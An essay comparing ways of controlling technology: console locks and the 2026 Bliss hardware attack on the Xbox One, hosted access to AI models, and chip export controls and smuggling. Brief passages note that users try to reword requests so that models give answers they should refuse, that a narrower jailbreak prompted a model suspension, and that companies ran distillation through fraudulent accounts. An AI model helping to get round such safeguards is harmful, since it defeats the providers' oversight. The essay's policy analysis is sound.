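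The formula uses the average gain per owner, but some console owners would gain much more than others. Suppose 100,000 of the million owners would each gain $500 and the rest nothing. The average gain is still $50, so the $80 method looks unprofitable, but those 100,000 people would pay for it. Together they would gain $50 million at a cost of $8.2 million, including the research. To deter them, a designer has to set the cost above what a keen pirate would save, which is presumably why Microsoft thought in terms of ten games instead of one.

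The formula also treats F as an investment that somebody has to recover. If Felix was right in his argument with Steil's readers, hobbyists often do the research for its own sake and then give it away. Then F hardly protects the manufacturer once the research is done, and each owner only has to compare v with c. A high F can still give the manufacturer more time, and v falls as a console ages and its owners move on to newer machines.

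### The break of March 2026

Markus Gaasedelen announced his Bliss attack at the reverse-engineering conference RE//verse, more than twelve years after the Xbox One's launch. The attack disturbs the chip's supply voltage twice, at precise moments, while the boot ROM is running. "If we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything," he told the audience (quoted in Pure Xbox, *The Day Has Finally Arrived*, 2026). No update can repair the flaw. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), the attack lets its user run unsigned code at every level and decrypt games and firmware.

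Bliss is a physical attack, but not one of those Microsoft had chosen to ignore. Harrison and colleagues class the supply voltage as another signal that an attacker can reach from the circuit board, and hold the designer responsible for it. Microsoft had tried to defend the boot ROM against this sort of interference, but the defence on the first consoles wasn't good enough.

The attack works only on the original 2013 Xbox One, not the later One S or One X. Even some of the original consoles may be safe, because Microsoft had switched on circuits that detect voltage disturbances by the end of 2014, according to The CyberSec Guru. People who watched the talk said on the forum Hacker News that these circuits had not been ready for the earliest chips. The later models also split the security work between two processor cores. Gaasedelen suspects that the detection circuits might be open to attack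 too, but he has no plans to test this.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* reports that each disturbance works about 1% of the time, so both succeed together in roughly one attempt in 10,000. An attacker therefore needs 10,000 attempts on average, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of success. It took millions of runs to find settings that worked even this often. The CyberSec Guru nevertheless reports that the finished attack succeeds within one to thirty minutes, which is possible only if an automated rig restarts the console many times a second.

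The parts are cheap for a user. He needs a small programmable circuit and several soldered changes to the main board, but not the oscilloscopes and custom instruments that Gaasedelen used for the research. Even if he pays someone to do the soldering, the total could easily be well under $600. Microsoft therefore seems to have missed its own target for the cost of breaking the first model.

The Bliss attack on the Xbox One probably didn't matter much by 2026. TechSpot judged the practical threat to Microsoft limited because newer machines had largely replaced the console, and it treated a commercial modchip based on Bliss as speculation. Hobbyists would still have to write convenient software before an ordinary owner could use the attack to play copied games. Several Hacker News users called the lock a clear success because it had kept piracy off the console for as long as Microsoft was selling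 it. Slides from a University of Waterloo course state more generally that a break does less economic damage if it comes late or requires a modchip.

The figure of twelve years depends on what counts as a break. A Hacker News user who says he helped write an earlier exploit, Collateral Damage, explained that it gave access to decrypted games but never took over the main operating system, so he didn't consider it a proper hack. Another user said people had copied games off the console with it. A publisher worried about leaks might date the first failure from then, though copying games is not the same as playing the copies on other consoles.

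Delaying attackers was enough for Microsoft because old games bring in little money, but it would not be enough for a smart card that stores money, because the money is worth as much to an attacker in the card's twelfth year as in its first. Judging whether a lock lasted long enough therefore requires knowing when what it protects stops being worth taking.

### Whether anybody was really trying

Many people think the Xbox One survived mainly because so few hackers cared about it. The fullest version of this argument is in an anonymous blog post, *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026). The post is not a careful source, since it takes Bliss to be the hacker's name, but that mistake doesn't affect its argument. Microsoft also released its own games on Windows, where pirates could get them more easily. The console had no unusual hardware for researchers to exploit. And anyone who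 wanted to run homemade programs could pay $19 for Developer Mode, an official setting that allowed it.

This explanation predates the break. In a December 2024 Hacker News discussion, one user suggested that Developer Mode was why there had been less interest in hacking the console. Others replied that programs running in it could use only part of the hardware. In the 2026 discussion, users added that Microsoft had since dropped the fee but required a government identity document and refused the mode to consoles it had banned from its online service.

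Developer Mode complicates the claim that hackers' weak motive, rather than good design, protected the console, because Microsoft may have designed the mode to weaken that motive. One Hacker News user recalled a Microsoft developer describing it as an intentional deterrent that would leave hobbyists with no reason to work with pirates. This account is second-hand, but such a deterrent would have made sense after Sony's experience with Linux.

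The overlap with PC games, by contrast, came from Microsoft's wider business, and a company that needs to protect something people can't get elsewhere couldn't copy it.

Some people who followed the console closely reject the whole explanation. One Hacker News user wrote that the hackers who had beaten the Xbox 360 "badly wanted to attack this system" but were outmatched. Another said that graduate students in security had worked on it from the start. A third suspected that hackers who had failed were now claiming they had never been interested. These recollections are anonymous, and none includes a record of who tried what. Still, they are the only direct testimony about failed attempts, and people who had ignored the console would have no failures to report.

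Motive affects which consoles people attack. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*, connects the recent surge of work on jailbreaking the PlayStation 5 with Sony's announcement that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. Microsoft had drawn less anger, partly because it was letting players turn their discs into digital licences. Barr's only evidence is the timing, and he notes that people had been jailbreaking PlayStations for years before the announcement. He also thinks that the vast majority of players will never bother to jailbreak anything. If he is right, the N in the formula should be the number of owners who might do it, which is far smaller than the number of consoles sold.

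### Telling strong engineering from weak motive

The Xbox One's survival doesn't settle the question by itself. A break fails to spread when v is small, but also when F or c is large, and in each case almost nobody modifies the console. Comparing it with the PlayStation 4 doesn't help much. The PlayStation 4 came out at the same time and was broken sooner, but it had both a different security design and more games that people couldn't play elsewhere.

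The difficulty of the eventual break is more informative. If the lock had survived only through neglect, the first capable person to make a serious attempt should have found it fairly easy. Gaasedelen began in early 2024 and needed about two years, with a good deal of help from AI in simulating the hardware, which suggests the engineering was strong. But he had never carried out a voltage attack before, and the basic technique was decades old. A well-funded team that started in 2014 might have finished long before the console went out of production. His result therefore doesn't show that the lock would have lasted twelve years against people who stood to make money from breaking it.

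His own reasons don't fit the usual account of motive either. According to The CyberSec Guru, he no longer plays video games and was interested in repairing and preserving old consoles. He also described the work as hunting dragons. Developer Mode could not deter him, and a reputation for being unhackable may attract researchers like him.

A better test would change the engineering but keep the motive for attacking it the same. Microsoft nearly created such a test when it improved the Xbox One's defences during production. The earlier and later consoles play largely the same games and offer the same Developer Mode, but only the later ones have working detection circuits. Now that Bliss is public, researchers have a starting point for attacking the later consoles too. If several of them try seriously and publish their failures, that would be good evidence that the engineering protects the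 consoles. If nobody tries, the later consoles' survival will be as hard to interpret as the first model's was.

The other useful test would be a console with strong protection and games that people badly want to copy. One Hacker News user proposed Nintendo's Switch 2 and predicted that it would still be uncracked in 2035. If he is right, weak motive would be a poor explanation, because Nintendo's own games generally don't come out on PC. An early crack would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either that the protection was weaker than he thought or that strong protection doesn't last when enough people want to break it.

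## The view that the gate belongs on the server

The Xbox One kept attackers out of its boot ROM for more than twelve years, but every console still contained the code Microsoft wanted to protect. Supporters of hosted access would avoid that risk by keeping the code on the provider's machines.

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gave this approach its usual name in AI policy. Shevlane argued that a developer has to restrict how people use an AI system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. Both are easier when the system runs in the developer's cloud than when it runs on the user's hardware. He could point only to early examples, but by 2026 developers normally sold the most capable models this way.

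### What the user never receives

When someone asks a chatbot a question, a web page or small app sends the text to the provider's data centre, the model runs there, and an answer comes back. A user who takes the app apart can learn how it communicates with the server but doesn't get the model.

This makes a successful attack worth less. Someone who breaks a console's security can keep using the method for as long as he refuses updates, as many PlayStation 3 owners did. But an attacker has to trick a server again every time, and the provider may have changed it since. In the earlier cost formula, the attacker spends F on finding a way in, and the provider can take it away from all n users at once.

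The provider can also see what people are doing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists what the developer of a hosted model can do about misuse: monitor requests, screen them automatically, ban users, improve its safeguards when people find weaknesses, and withdraw the model. The developer permanently loses all these options once the weights are public. A console maker can also release fixes, but they work only on consoles whose owners install them, and the maker cannot see what an offline console is running.

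Server-side control doesn't help if the provider fails to recognise misuse. Users can try to word requests so that a model gives answers it is supposed to refuse, and Anthropic said in its June 2026 statement that it suspected no model could yet resist this perfectly. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly, but Anthropic understood that the government had ordered the suspension because it had learned of a narrower method. Once a provider hears about such a method, it can try to block it for everyone at once, but until then it may keep serving the attacker.

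### Consoles that depend on a network

Console makers have long used servers to back up their device locks. When a console connects to the maker's network, it identifies itself and reports which software it runs, and the maker can refuse the connection. In November 2009 Microsoft barred modified Xbox 360s from its online service, with press estimates at the time ranging from about 600,000 to a million consoles.

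Sony does the same with the PlayStation 5. After hackers released a new jailbreak in September 2026, *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here* (Harper, 2026) warned that using it could lead to permanent bans on both the user's account and the console's hardware ID. Without the hardware ban, the owner could open another account. A banned owner may also lose access to games he has paid for, especially those sold only as downloads.

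The threat of a ban changes the calculation an owner makes before breaking the lock. As before, v is what he gains and c is what the method costs him. If p is the chance of a ban and L is what he would lose, breaking the lock is worthwhile only when

v > c + p·L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that free games are worth $50 to a console owner and the jailbreak is a free download. If jailbreaking carries a 30% chance of a ban that would take away $200 worth of online play and purchased games, his expected loss is $60, which should put him off. But a ban would hardly affect an owner who never goes online.

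Bans therefore protect the network much better than the games, because a modified console can play copied single-player games offline for years. The network also has to rely on the console's reports about itself, which an owner who controls the console can falsify unless its attestation still works. Console makers get the full benefit of hosting only for the parts of the product that run on their servers.

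### What AI developers ask of their users

AI developers that host the entire model can set conditions on any use of it. Claude Help Center's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Anthropic asks some users for a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes for a live selfie. Users must have the physical document, not a photocopy, screenshot or digital ID. Anthropic may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during a routine check, or for other safety and legal reasons.

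According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a company spokesman said that a policy change due on 8 July would affect only a small subset of users, whose accounts had been flagged but not banned. They could appeal by submitting government ID. Most customers can probably still use Claude without showing a passport.

OpenAI introduced a similar check in 2025 for organisations that use some of its advanced models through its application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests. Someone in the organisation has to show a government ID, and each ID can be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days, which slows down anyone trying to open many accounts. In February 2026 the company added a separate identity check for people who want wider access for cybersecurity work.

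Both companies also restrict access by region and exclude China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restriction to companies that are more than half owned by firms from excluded countries, wherever those companies are based. The provider can check some of this from payment details and network addresses, but a determined customer can disguise both.

Hosting also lets a developer release a model in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to a limited group of organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Access to Mythos 5 also returned in stages. The US government allowed Anthropic to restore it to selected government organisations on 26 June, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures, records that the whole order ended four days later.

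### What happened to PGP and LLaMA

People who doubt that anyone can control software often cite PGP, an encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. US law then classed strong encryption as a munition, and the government spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported it illegally. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, since the export rules treated printed material differently. The government dropped the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann, and the investigation did nothing to remove the copies.

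The AI equivalent is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta sent the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed to its conditions. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people could keep sharing the files with one another.

Meta did have a gate, but everyone who got through it received a complete copy. If each of 1,000 approved researchers independently had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one would do so is

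1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The numbers are invented, but they show why careful vetting is not enough when many people hold the file. If Meta had hosted the model instead, any one of the 1,000 could have passed on only his account, and Meta could have closed it.

PGP and LLaMA are therefore good evidence that a publisher cannot recall software, but they are poor evidence against hosting, because neither was hosted. They do show what would happen if a hosted model leaked, because its weights are also a file, stored on the provider's machines. A thief or dishonest employee who published that file would end the provider's control over the model as completely as the 4chan user ended Meta's. The advantage of hosting is that far fewer people can do this, and the provider chooses them and can watch them.

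### Resold accounts and copied answers

A provider can refuse only the people it can identify. A reseller opens or steals accounts and sells access to them, so the provider sees the reseller's account instead of the actual user. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

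This is clear evidence that attackers get around the gate, but the agency named the two routes together without saying which mattered more. It also said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The victims might have been attacked even if every provider had kept its newest model perfectly secure.

Providers can respond to resale by asking for identity documents, limiting accounts and closing suspicious ones. Each account then costs the reseller something to open and may stop working at any time. In the terms used for device locks, resale has a cost per user, c, that the provider can keep raising. A console maker cannot raise c for consoles it has already sold if the break can be copied.

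Distillation, in which customers send a model a very large number of questions and train a competing model to answer in the same way, is harder to deal with. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach, so a provider has to find the pattern across many accounts. Google reported the same month that one campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts.

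Anthropic could close the accounts, but it could not recall the answers, which were already saved on someone else's computers. If the copier then publishes the weights of its own model, anyone can download what that model has learned. This is close to a copyable break, since one company pays for the copying and everyone else benefits at almost no cost.

A distilled model, however, may have learned only some of the original's skills. It is also unclear how much of the progress in Chinese models comes from distillation, because their developers do a great deal of their own research. The companies making the accusations compete with the ones they accuse, so their claims about the importance of the copying should be treated with some caution. Still, the account numbers show that thousands of false customers got through the gate before the provider removed them.

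### How export law treats a hosted model

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 would cover deploying AI models overseas if the models contain restricted technology, but not giving foreigners access to them through websites, apps, APIs or other online software services. A Chinese company could therefore serve a foreign customer from its own computers without a licence under these rules, but might need one to install the same model on the customer's computers.

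The draft adds 23 AI technologies to China's export catalogue and would ban the export of some of them. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives examples, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or important government work.

China would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This makes sense because a licence requirement cannot recall a file that people around the world already have. Open-source exports that still need a licence would go through a simpler procedure. The consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers while they wait for the final rules.

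The draft fits the argument for hosting fairly well. If a model stays on a Chinese company's servers, the Chinese government could later order the company to cut off foreign users. Commercial interests also favor hosting. AsiaOne notes that the distinction could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad.

In June the US government had taken almost the opposite approach, using export law to bar foreigners from two models that never left Anthropic's control. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. This resembles the older "deemed export" principle in US law, which treats giving controlled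 technology to a foreigner in America as exporting it to that person's country.

Earlier US policy on models had focused on their weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but it exempted open weights. The Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

The US Commerce Department has long held that renting out time on a computer does not count as exporting it, so a foreign company barred from buying an advanced AI chip could often rent the same chip in a data centre elsewhere. In May 2025 the department warned cloud providers that they may need a licence if they know a customer from China is training a model for weapons or military intelligence. The House of Representatives went further in January 2026 by passing the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would bring remote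 use of controlled hardware under export law.

Governments can also supervise hosted models more easily than open ones, because a hosted model always has an operator who can comply. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but reportedly did not cover open ones when the article appeared. If that remains so, open models will receive less scrutiny before release than closed ones, even though nobody can withdraw them afterward.

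### The cost of depending on one gate

The power to cut off access makes hosting attractive to a regulator, but it is also a risk for everyone who relies on the service. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 without notice three days after its launch and went without it for more than two weeks. The company said the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern, so customers had little way to judge whether the problem affected them or how long it would last. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look at how deeply they had built AI models into their work and to plan for losing access.

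If Anthropic had already collected every customer's passport, it might have been able to obey the order without shutting out Americans. But every customer would have had to hand over sensitive documents, including the great majority who had done nothing suspicious. SC Media reports that users had already criticised the outside company that runs Anthropic's identity checks for how long it keeps their data. A provider can enforce a rule about people more precisely if it knows more about them, but some users will consider giving up that information worse than an occasional shutdown.

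Open weights avoid many of these problems. AISI, which warns about their risks, also points out that users can run them privately without sending any data to the developer. Users can also build on a model knowing that nobody will change or retire it. A hospital or a small software company may reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that it can keep.

Some of the power could move to a public authority. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes different levels of access for learning, exploration and frontier work, with regulators instead of developers administering them. This would answer the complaint that a private company decides who may use an important technology. It would not have helped Anthropic's customers in June, because the government ordered the cutoff.

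### How soon people can download an equal

A gate on the server can become useless even if no one gets past it. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, people refused by the company running the gate can use that model instead.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest measurement of this delay. For each open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as well on a common index to when the open model's weights came out. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November with a score of 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

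Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 177 days before 3 December. Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreigners from using the model. Less than five months after that order, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on this index. If the government had kept its order, it would still have controlled foreigners' access to Fable 5 in November, but they would have had another model of about the same general ability.

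General ability may be the wrong comparison, because the government was apparently concerned about hacking. AISI tested open models' hacking skills on short tasks and in simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Open-weight models* has also tracked the general gap.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
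|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general ability | 93 days |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI did find that the gap on its own tests had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The public tests may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One possible reason is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions.

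Capabilities take even longer to reach ordinary people, because the largest open models need far more memory than a home computer has. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. Organised criminals and governments don't have to wait, since they can rent or buy larger machines.

Supporters of hosting can reply that a few months are valuable. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best hosted models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. This applies to servers the argument that a lock only has to hold long enough, and it works if defenders use the time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM-5.3, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers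 had published those fixes but had not yet delivered them to users, so a model some months behind the best ones could still do serious damage.

The server protects a particular model very well, as long as nobody steals or publishes its weights. But it has kept other developers' open models from matching that model's capabilities for only about two to ten months, depending on the test. That is similar to many of the console locks in Steil's table and far shorter than the Xbox One's twelve years. The provider cannot do much to lengthen this period, because it depends on what other developers choose to publish. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If China did limit access and its companies stopped publishing their best weights, hosted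 American models would probably go unmatched for longer, since by Raschka's measure the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

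## The view that AI is best controlled through chips

A company that hosts its model can turn customers away, but it can't stop a rival from training an equally good model and publishing it. Supporters of chip controls think a government can at least slow that rival down, because training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and very few companies can supply them.

People who favor controlling AI through chips start from the fact that a file is easier to move than a machine. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits a second can copy it in a little over two hours, and the original stays where it was. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so moving 10,000 of those chips in their usual servers means moving more than 160 tonnes of equipment.

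### Four properties of computing hardware

The best-known version of this argument appears in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. The paper compares hardware with the other things a developer needs, such as data and algorithms, and names four properties that make hardware easier to govern.

Computing power is detectable, because a large training run needs a data centre full of chips that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas nobody can withhold a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and know how fast each one is. Its supply is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made more than 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to *The Architecture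 of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips.

Being able to count chips lets a government estimate what somebody could train with them. The total number of operations is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the number of seconds. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. If 10,000 of them run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, the total is

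10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25

A rule can therefore limit training by limiting chips, without anyone inspecting the software.

None of this requires a lock on the chip. A lawful buyer can do what he likes with it, so the many game consoles whose locks have been broken don't count against this view.

Supply controls also fail more gradually than controls on files, because a control that some chips evade still stops the rest. One smuggled chip is nearly useless for training a leading model, and a smuggler who has delivered 5,000 chips must do the same work again to deliver another 5,000.

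Later versions of the argument have mostly been about China. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that keeping China from acquiring millions of chips depended on well-enforced controls. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers these controls hold back, so he has a commercial interest in the controls as well as a security argument for them.

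In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, drafted a treaty that relies on the same properties for a different purpose. It would require owners in every country, including the United States, to move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. This would be far more ambitious than an export ban, because governments would have to find chips that people already own.

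### How many chips get through

The most quoted figure for AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 140,000. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, repeats this figure and values the chips at $5–7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each.

The figure comes from a 2025 study that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Because nobody keeps records of smuggled goods, they combined scattered public evidence, such as press reports of particular deals, with assumptions about how much those reports had missed. Their estimates ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Quoting only the median makes the estimate sound much more certain than it is.

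CSIS gives larger numbers, which need even more careful interpretation. It cites analysts' estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips had reached China through grey markets since October 2022. But Nvidia designed these chips to be sold lawfully in China, so the total may include ordinary sales. CSIS also reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, Huawei deceived the one manufacturer that the argument for chip controls relies on, and didn't need to smuggle finished American chips.

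Prosecutors have uncovered only a small part of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At the prices implied above, that would be roughly 3,200 to 4,500 chips, or 2–3% of the median estimate for 2024. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They alleged that the group had set out dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. If the allegations are true, one group of insiders moved more than many small smugglers could.

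Attention has since turned to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that documents revealed $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts. The size of the contracts explains the attention but does not show that any chips went to China.

Whether the controls are working depends on what one compares the smuggling with. Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $115 billion in the financial year that roughly matches 2024, so $5–7 billion of smuggled chips would be about 4–6% of that. A customs service might consider that a fairly good result. But 140,000 chips would fill fourteen clusters of 10,000, and a Chinese developer needs only one or two such clusters to train a strong model.

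### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese developer can also avoid smugglers by renting chips in another country, which has usually been lawful. CSIS considers this a serious loophole.

Renting also limits how much a crackdown on smuggling can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smuggled chip costs $45,000 and that renting the same computing abroad costs $50,000 over the chip's useful life. If the government stopped all smuggling, a developer who had been buying smuggled chips could rent instead for $5,000 more per chip, which is probably too little to change anyone's plans. A developer with secret work might pay much more to keep the machines at home, but most commercial training doesn't need to be done there.

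The US government and Nvidia both moved to close this gap at the end of 2026. The annual defence bill released in December would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). A week earlier, Nvidia had announced that "neo-clouds", smaller companies that sell computing power, would have to use a special tool to verify who and where their users are. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) adds that the company would apply a Commerce Department licensing rule to data centres anywhere in the world that serve restricted countries, including China.

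These measures would turn part of the chip control into hosted access, with the same vulnerability to resellers and false identities. But a data centre operator can cut off access to a rented chip immediately, whereas control over a smuggled chip is permanently lost.

### Limits that smuggling figures don't capture

Even a perfectly enforced control on chips would weaken as developers learned to do more with fewer of them. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. A result that takes 90,000 chips today would take 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after. A country limited by the controls to 10,000 chips would achieve it two years late.

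Supporters of chip controls reply that the country with more chips can use the better methods too, and so stay ahead. This is a good answer if the aim is to keep a lead over a rival, but not if it is to keep a particular dangerous ability away from everyone else, because that ability keeps getting cheaper to develop whichever country leads.

Both sides cite DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models surprised American investors in January 2025. CSIS treats it as evidence that controls can delay China's progress but not decisively block it. But CSIS also says DeepSeek used a mix of chips bought before the ban, sanctioned imports and smuggled hardware, so its success is partly evidence of poor enforcement. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to credit American policy, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

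Distributed training could make large projects harder to find. Normally the chips in a training run exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in one building. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each group of chips work alone for hundreds of steps before it shares an update. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents. The model was far smaller than the leading ones then. The method mainly weakens detectability, since a developer could divide a project among many ordinary-looking sites. The developer would still need roughly as many chips in total and have to buy them from the same few companies.

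If China can make enough good chips itself, the supply will no longer be concentrated in places where the US and its allies can control it. CSIS says Beijing has used earlier export controls to justify large investments in domestic chip firms such as Biren and Moore Threads. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long argued for selling more chips to China so that Chinese companies would stay dependent on American technology and have less reason to develop their own.

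Nvidia's experience with the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market, counts against Huang's argument. The Trump administration reversed its restriction on the H20 in mid-2025. Within weeks, according to CSIS, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. Nvidia denied building in any backdoors. The Chinese government was apparently reluctant to depend on American chips even when it could buy them.

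The H20 reversal also shows that a supply control can end without anyone evading it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still allows sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case. The defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer, for at least 18 months. A government that controls a chokepoint can also use it in bargaining, so the control may last only as long as the government's current policy.

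### The Chip Security Act

An export licence specifies where a chip should go, but officials often can't tell where it is a year later. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to verify that their chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

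The committee's version doesn't specify a technology. It defines a "chip security mechanism" as any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure that serves the purpose. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) explains that the text lists several options, including periodic inspections of the buyer's premises, and that any one of them is enough. The Commerce Department chooses which. It could choose a check in which the chip exchanges signals with servers at known positions, so that the travel time shows roughly where the chip is. It could also rely on paperwork and visits, which would require no new function in the chip.

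Rehman, who says she has no legal background, quotes the deadlines and compares them with the original bill's.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if judged appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

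The first three periods run from the day the bill becomes law. If it became law in December 2026, exporters might not need a basic mechanism until December 2027, or a stronger one until about the end of 2030. These are maximum periods, so the department could move faster. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened them.

She also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a buyer who expects a visit can move the evidence. The Super Micro charges suggest this is a realistic worry. The requirement applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. A chip already in a foreign data centre would seem to escape it until somebody moved or resold it, just as the FCC's router rule did not apply to existing routers.

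The bill's opponents mostly object to the location check. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that it would add a new way to break into chips that American government agencies and hospitals also use. It also doubts that officials would learn much from a chip's location, since a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's regional cloud or be used by a Chinese shell company to train a model. CSIS adds that some data centres deliberately have no internet connection and that large operators rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond has not necessarily been stolen.

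Opponents of the original bill also feared a kill switch, because the Senate text required officials to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that the bill expressly does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Both descriptions can be accurate, since Congress can order a study of a mechanism without requiring its installation. The fund also points out that sites without an internet connection could comply through inspections. This answers the complaint about feasibility, but it gives up the automatic check at the sites where an inspector's mistake would be hardest to avoid.

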